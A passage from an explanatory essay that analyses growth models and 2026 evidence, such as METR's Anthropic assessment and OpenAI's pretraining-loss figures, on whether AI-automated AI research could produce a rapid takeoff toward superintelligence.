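The last two rows both count as explosions, because efficiency would reach infinity in a finite time if the equation held forever. But with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 the process takes 15 years, and for the first several years it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth. Even with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4 it takes four years, twice the upper limit for a sudden takeoff.

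These times are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so the starting speed matters as much as the exponents. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the first doubling would take 3.6 months. The 15-year explosion would then take four and a half years, and the four-year one about 15 months. Replacing human researchers with many more AI researchers could shorten the first doubling further.

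A thousandfold gain in efficiency turns 10,000 automated researchers into 10 million of the same ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) therefore calls the process a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How long does one trip around the loop take?

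Ord's main concern is whether the standard model exaggerates how explosive the loop can be. Part of the trouble is its use of a simple power of A. More generally, we can write dA/dt = f(A), where f is any function that stays positive. Each small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, growth has a vertical asymptote at time t*. It is finite for any power of A above 1, so in the standard model all growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote.

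Ord shows that this isn't true in general. If f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite and the solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t). Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. It grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. Ord accepts that few functions give growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time, and that a small increase in the difficulty of finding ideas could push growth out of this range.

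The gap becomes much wider once the model includes delays. A better algorithm can't help with research until somebody has used it to build and test a new system. Ord calls the time one trip around this loop takes the "generation time". If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so progress can't reach a vertical asymptote, however large the gains. But if generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, even a small fixed gain per trip produces an asymptote.

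The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years, computer speed would be infinite.

If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After just under four years, computers are 32 times as fast, and from then on their speed doubles every month. The minimum delay removes the asymptote, but speed still grows 4,096-fold a year, so the takeoff would still be fast for anyone living through it.

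Ord makes a similar point about danger, noting that even if AI only sped up research by a constant factor of ten, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

He thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. In a 2025 study of software explosions, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI that keeps shortening its own training runs, which would let the loop speed up until training time also reached a minimum.

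Ord finds it plausible that growth would go through four phases. It would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerate as AI removes human delays, settle into a much faster exponential rate at machine speed, and finally level off. It might level off far below any ultimate limit on intelligence, for example because the AI lacks data about parts of the world or because neural networks have their own limits.

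This makes early evidence hard to interpret. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That function has no asymptote, although many people would take those three months for the start of an explosion towards infinity. Whether an asymptote exists depends on the whole future course of f(A), so no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule it out without strong assumptions.

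The choice of measure also matters. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates time horizons mainly from software tasks. A time horizon could go to infinity simply because a model stopped making mistakes on such tasks, and the model might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

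### More researchers or better ones?

The standard model also assumes that enough weak researchers can equal a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

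Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only humans can do. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of work on one slows the whole project, just as fast programmers don't help much if nobody can decide what to build. AI can then progress in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work each chip produces on those tasks.

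Neither can make up for a lack of the other. If only efficiency improves, the company gets an enormous supply of AI labour for some tasks and waits for its human staff to do the others. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to spread itself over more tasks. A software explosion therefore has to meet two conditions:

- Efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- Capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

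Here λ and β have the same meanings as before. When the general level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, the work done per chip rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent. The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when extra work on one task can more easily make up for a shortage of work on another.

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, but both returns equal ratios of growth rates that researchers can estimate. For efficiency, Tadepalli uses growth of about 2.5-fold a year in AI efficiency and 2.4-fold a year in staff at leading AI companies. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors (0.92 ÷ 0.86) gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

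For capability, he starts from METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. He then uses the time people take on METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs humans. Together with σ = 0.61, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

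Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges he considers consistent with published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, resulting in an explosion. In another 37 percent only efficiency fell short, in 7 percent only capability did, and in 7 percent both did. He warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he had to choose.

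Meeting the conditions wouldn't guarantee a dramatic speedup either. In the standard model, with returns of 1.07, β = 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, a thousandfold gain would take nine years, compared with ten under steady growth. The asymptote would be 42 years away. Many of Tadepalli's simulated explosions must be this mild, because his median for the smaller of the two returns is 0.99.

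Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. Three of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines are close to one another: 1.17 a year from the falling price of running models that can answer a fixed set of science questions, 0.99 from language model training and 0.92 from image recognition. The fourth is only 0.09. It comes from the work by Gundlach and colleagues that attributed most past gains to the transformer and to better scaling, and it covers only the improvements that didn't depend on building larger models.

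The low estimate of 0.09 deserves more weight than it gets in an average of four estimates. A software explosion has to happen with a fixed stock of chips, so gains that appear only when companies build bigger machines might mostly stop. If 0.09 is right, efficiency returns are about 0.1 and no software explosion is possible in this model. But the estimate comes from experiments on very small networks. The highest estimate, 1.17, measures the cost of running AI rather than training it, which is what Tadepalli needs. However, it relies on a few openly available models over less than two years.

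Other researchers also put the returns near the threshold. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. An explosion is more likely under their range than under his own figures, but they start with research that AI has already fully automated, while he asks whether automation can proceed fast enough.

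Tadepalli's model may make an explosion look too easy because it includes the compute for running AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments or for training new models. Two other simplifications may make an explosion look too hard. Some tasks always remain human-only, though their share keeps shrinking, so the model can't represent a company that doesn't need human researchers. It also treats an AI with far better research judgment than any person as only an efficient worker on that task.

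The high figure for capability is also less certain than it seems. METR's tasks have clear goals, and when Epoch tested models on its own employees' work, the models did worst on tasks that required judgment. If much of the AI research that humans still do requires judgment, doubling the time horizon may automate much less than 60 percent of it.

### Would a shortage of experiments stop the loop?

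The largest omission in the argument for a fast takeoff is the chips needed for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training networks, so a million automated researchers with the same number of chips as before might spend most of their time waiting for results. But they might need fewer experiments, because they could design each one more carefully and choose better ideas to test.

Economists describe this tradeoff with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for total research effort F:

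F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, γ is the weight on compute, and the elasticity is 1/(1−ρ). The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, if the two inputs start equal and have equal weights.

| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the effort | 2 times the effort |
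| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

With an elasticity below 1, effort soon reaches a ceiling. The loop can then accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because if it were true, a constant staff of human researchers could have produced an explosion without any AI.

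With an elasticity above 1, an explosion requires λ > β, as in the standard model. At exactly 1, it requires (1−γ)λ > β. If γ is one half, the case with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4 changes from a four-year explosion to steady exponential growth, and the case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 slows down instead of exploding. Eth and Davidson's returns of 1 to 4 would therefore support an explosion only if labour can replace compute fairly easily.

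Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. They got an elasticity of 2.58, well above the level required for an explosion.

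But the relevant input may be the number of experiments near the size of the best current models, and these have become much more expensive as models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

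The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the lower estimate. The higher estimate should have held up when they added model size to the calculation, but it didn't, which is some evidence against it.

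More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the problem. They reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but they also make it worthwhile to train a more powerful leading model, so the size of a realistic test of the next idea grows at the same rate. A better ability to predict full-scale results from small experiments could help, but this may be difficult. Because the transformer's advantage grew with scale, a company that relied on small tests in 2017 might have underrated the most valuable idea of the decade. AI might learn to spot such ideas earlier, but we can't tell from the spending data from 2014 to 2024, because AI was doing little of the research.

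The loop can also strengthen or weaken over time. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress might accelerate for a while and then stop when human judgment, data or compute runs short. In their rough calibration, self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and say this figure has been rising.

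### From automated coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* remains the best-known account of a takeoff driven by automated research. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario rather than the team's median forecast. For each stage towards superintelligence, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI and how much AI would speed them up. A stage that would take humans ten years, for example, would take six months if AI made research 20 times faster. Each stage provides better AI researchers for the next, and in the team's calculations each doubling of the speed-up took about 70% as long as the one before.

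In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced those calculations with a more detailed model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages:

- AI automates coding. This stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a leading company's entire coding staff.
- AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Once its taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI can do all the company's software research.
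- AI improves itself without needing human researchers, until it reaches superintelligence or runs into a limit. The project counts an AI as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at nearly every intellectual task.

The project gives research taste the central role because experiments are scarce. Once coding is automated, speeding it up further helps less and less, since the company can't run many more experiments, but better taste gets more out of each one. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of the research speed-up come sooner than the last.

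Whether this happens depends on how quickly taste improves compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find. It doesn't happen with the median settings chosen by Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, because each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. Doublings speed up in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* calculations.

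If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings take about six and a half months at the *AI 2027* ratio of 0.7 and more than four years at a ratio of 1.2. Takeoffs in the new model are faster than a ratio of 1.2 alone would produce, because the company's supply of chips also grows and automated coding still helps a little. A fast takeoff in this model can therefore happen without a software explosion in the strict sense.

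Lifland adjusted the model's results for things it omits, such as AI that designs and produces chips, and estimated a 30 percent chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 60 percent chance within three. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview published in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten. The median is at the upper limit for a sudden takeoff, so even Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks a slower takeoff is about as likely as a sudden one.

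Lifland's forecasts of dates have moved more. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for the automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028. They cited faster growth in time horizons and the sudden popularity of coding agents.

METR's researchers had criticised the model's dependence on time horizons. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project partly answered this in its next update by adding two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. It reports that all three methods give similar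 dates. Kokotajlo finds the agreement somewhat reassuring, but the same few people guessed important settings for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views.

The update also found that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. These forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

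The most important change for the takeoff was to make the simulated company carry out training runs before it could benefit from better software. Ord considers this kind of delay decisive, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, went further and gave a 25 percent chance that hidden delays of this sort impose a minimum of six months. Lifland moved his settings for research taste toward faster takeoffs after early results from P-Zero Research showed Claude Opus 5 about level with human experts at judging research questions that have checkable answers.

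The evidence is still weakest on research taste. Lifland said in the interview that almost nobody had publicly studied how fast taste improves, although he considers that rate the most important number for a fast takeoff. P-Zero's result is a start, but AI companies most need good taste where answers are slow and expensive to check. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for dates, and thinks disputes about how to build such a model matter more for now than better measurements.

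This kind of takeoff would come with more warning than Byrnes's, because LLMs are already widely used and an automated coder would transform software work first. The warning could still be short, since a company can use its best model for research before releasing it.

Automated research could also lead to the kind of method Byrnes expects. Kokotajlo thinks the most plausible weaknesses of current AI are that it needs too much data and can't keep learning on the job. He doubts that companies must fix either before AI can speed up research dramatically, and expects new paradigms soon after it does. A company with millions of automated researchers and the world's largest data centres might then develop a brain-like method, and could start training it at full scale the same week.

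## How much is AI speeding up AI research so far?

For years, most estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research came from mathematical models with guessed inputs. In late 2026, two companies released better data. Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that estimates time horizons, study its internal records, and OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text. Both datasets suggest that progress sped up during the past year, but by very different amounts, and neither directly measures AI's contribution.

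### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees studied Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

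Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the details could help other developers speed up. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

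The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. A statistical procedure gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the scores that together best reproduce all the results. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks.

METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew the graph gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

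The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the bigger uncertainty about the scale itself. Nobody can observe whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much ability as a point lower down, so analysts have to assume how difficulty is spread across tasks. When METR tried other assumptions, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there has been hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic now makes almost three years of its old progress every year.

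The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

An important limit on all of these figures is that they cover only "well-specified tasks". A benchmark needs a task that can be stated exactly and a result that can be graded. Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks like that, so scores may rise fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks measure. Much of research also requires judgment about what to do next, even after a well-run experiment has given a clear answer. Models did worst on that kind of judgment in Epoch's workplace tests.

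### Is AI the cause?

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that share implies it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR calls the 80 percent a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

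Staff gave much higher estimates of their own speedup in informal polls in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. In May, it criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research showing that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Even if the answers are right, someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait just as long for the training run.

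Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the amount of code its staff merged, and Kwa, a METR researcher, considered what this implies about research speed. If researchers once spent half their time coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their output of code. An eightfold rise means either that the other work is not such a strict bottleneck or that much of the new code matters less than the old. A reader suggested that teams may now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions.

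*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a collection of posts that has continued through 2026, challenges METR's explanation more directly. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore had only one doubling. If reasoning models had doubled the pace of the whole field and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did at first. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

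Nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR warned that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger. But it explains why the acceleration started better than why it continued, and METR already attributes much of the start to causes other than AI. METR's reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether they rule out this explanation. More time would help distinguish the two explanations, because a late gain from reinforcement learning should raise the pace once, whereas AI that improves AI research should keep raising it.

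A third possibility is that much of the rise was a single jump. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, belonged to a new, larger class of models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), accepts that the public models alone could show one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule this out. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits well. That would mean the pace has risen, but by less than METR's main figure.

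The size of the effect surprised many forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of evidence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what a modern model can do comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how well it does this:

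loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

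METR notes that standard scaling laws predict the opposite. In the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the curve should flatten if compute grows steadily. Better algorithms found with the help of AI are one possible explanation for a steeper fall.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this explanation, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, then applied two years of saved-up ideas and spare computing power within a few months. gw does not claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

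The older models fit this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The factor of seven is therefore large partly because the earlier rate was so low. METR's two lines give an average fall of about 0.047 a year over the whole four years, and the recent rate is only 3.3 times that.

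The loss is also a poor guide to how much a model can do, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced most of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but ECI capability scores of 127 and 149. The best ECI score rose by roughly 14 points a year after September 2024, so that difference equals about a year and a half of industry-wide progress.

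The opposite mismatch also occurred when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but ECI and another capability index, MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, from a research note of 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model that predicts the next token better may gain less than expected on problems that need long answers. METR says it reviewed this note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

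OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. It also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their losses per token can't be compared without a correction. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape results from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Anthropic responded with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says that loss is a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining. But nobody has a formula for predicting particular abilities from a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

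### Measures from outside the companies

Independent measures show that AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. At the time, AI agents were far too weak to run research. Epoch links both changes to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

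In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by comparing how well a single straight trend and various accelerating ones fitted four measures of AI ability. Three of the measures had accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, had not. In WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. If that is right, even the 2024 acceleration was partly limited to the kinds of task that companies trained models on.

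More recent scores suggest some further acceleration. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro, the best model of November 2025, at 153 on the index. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, it scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. That gain of 21 points in a year is about 1.5 times the earlier rate of 14 points a year, and this multiple is close to METR's figure for all developers. But the comparison uses only two scores, Epoch re-estimates old scores as it adds data, and METR still treated the index as on trend in its December note.

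Time horizons have also been growing faster. METR first estimated that they doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure one of its researchers explained on AXRP.

The doubling rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it is often an average of a few successful attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons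 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

However, equal steps on this scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth up to 2025 came from moving through this easy range. The best models are now well past it, so if their horizons keep doubling at the same rate, their underlying ability is growing faster than before.

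Checking whether they do is getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update. Longer tasks cost more to build, and timing people doing them takes longer.

Other tests measure AI research itself. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 by where the idea came from and how deep a change it made. AI agents have begun to appear in the record history. The contest is useful because everyone can read the code behind each record, but it rewards only ideas that work at small scale, where even the transformer's advantage was modest.

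*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, comes closest to measuring the skill that the AI Futures Project considers decisive for a fast takeoff. It tests research taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so coding skill doesn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they started 2026 at roughly a quarter of the best experts' level.

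This matters for the argument that a shortage of chips will hold back automated research, because a lab that gets 2.3 times as much from each experiment benefits much as if it had 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. But the experts were recruits working on short tasks, and AI companies need taste most in experiments that take weeks and fill a large cluster. Good taste on small experiments may not carry over to choosing a research programme.

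### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Ajeya Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

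In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. Anthropic expressed less certainty in a confidential version, which METR read. METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, though Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

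In early November, Anthropic wrote in the documents for its planned share sale that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the evidence METR reported was enough to show that Anthropic had already met it.

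### From a doubling to superintelligence within a year?

Cotra starts from the premise that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. She also argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A model's overall ability depends on both the compute used to train it and how efficiently the developers use that compute. AI assistance affects mainly the second. Suppose that efficiency gains used to supply a share s of all progress, and that compute keeps growing as before. To multiply the overall pace by p, efficiency must then improve faster by a factor of:

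r = 1 + (p − 1)/s

With a doubling and a share between a half and two thirds, r is 2.5 to 3, the range Cotra suggests. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to grow by a factor of r². Allowing for uncertainty about r, Cotra gets a factor of 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but both figures are very rough.

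The result depends heavily on which of METR's estimates is right. The table shows the results of applying the same steps to four of them. This assumes that AI causes all of the acceleration, and does not yet adjust for ideas getting harder to find.

| Pace compared with before | Efficiency gains needed | Increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
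| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.35 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

The calculation assumes that labour can replace compute fairly well. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort, which would not be enough to double the pace of progress. So if METR is right about both the doubling and AI's share of it, the tightest compute bottlenecks are unlikely, unless AI also saves compute through better-chosen experiments, as *TasteVal* suggests it can.

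Predicting superintelligence within a year also requires assuming that the pace of AI progress will keep rising. If the pace stays at twice the old one, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it starts at twice the old pace and doubles every six months, they will bring 15 years' worth. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, similarly extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

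One doubling of pace is weak evidence for this. In the standard growth model, doubling the pace once halves every waiting time, so a thousandfold gain in efficiency that would have taken ten years takes five. It doesn't show whether each later doubling of efficiency will come faster than the last, which depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. To estimate that, researchers would need to see the pace change again while compute and staff grew as before. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning and gw is right about pretraining, the doubling also came partly from causes that cannot repeat.

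The figures also describe progress that a company improving LLMs has made on tasks with clear answers. They are weak evidence of how soon anyone will find a brain-like method, since nobody can yet specify that task well enough to grade it. AI that cuts the time needed to program an idea from two days to an hour would also help a small team working on the cortex test its theories faster. But faster testing won't produce the missing idea if neither the team nor the AI has thought of it.

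## What could stretch the change over decades?

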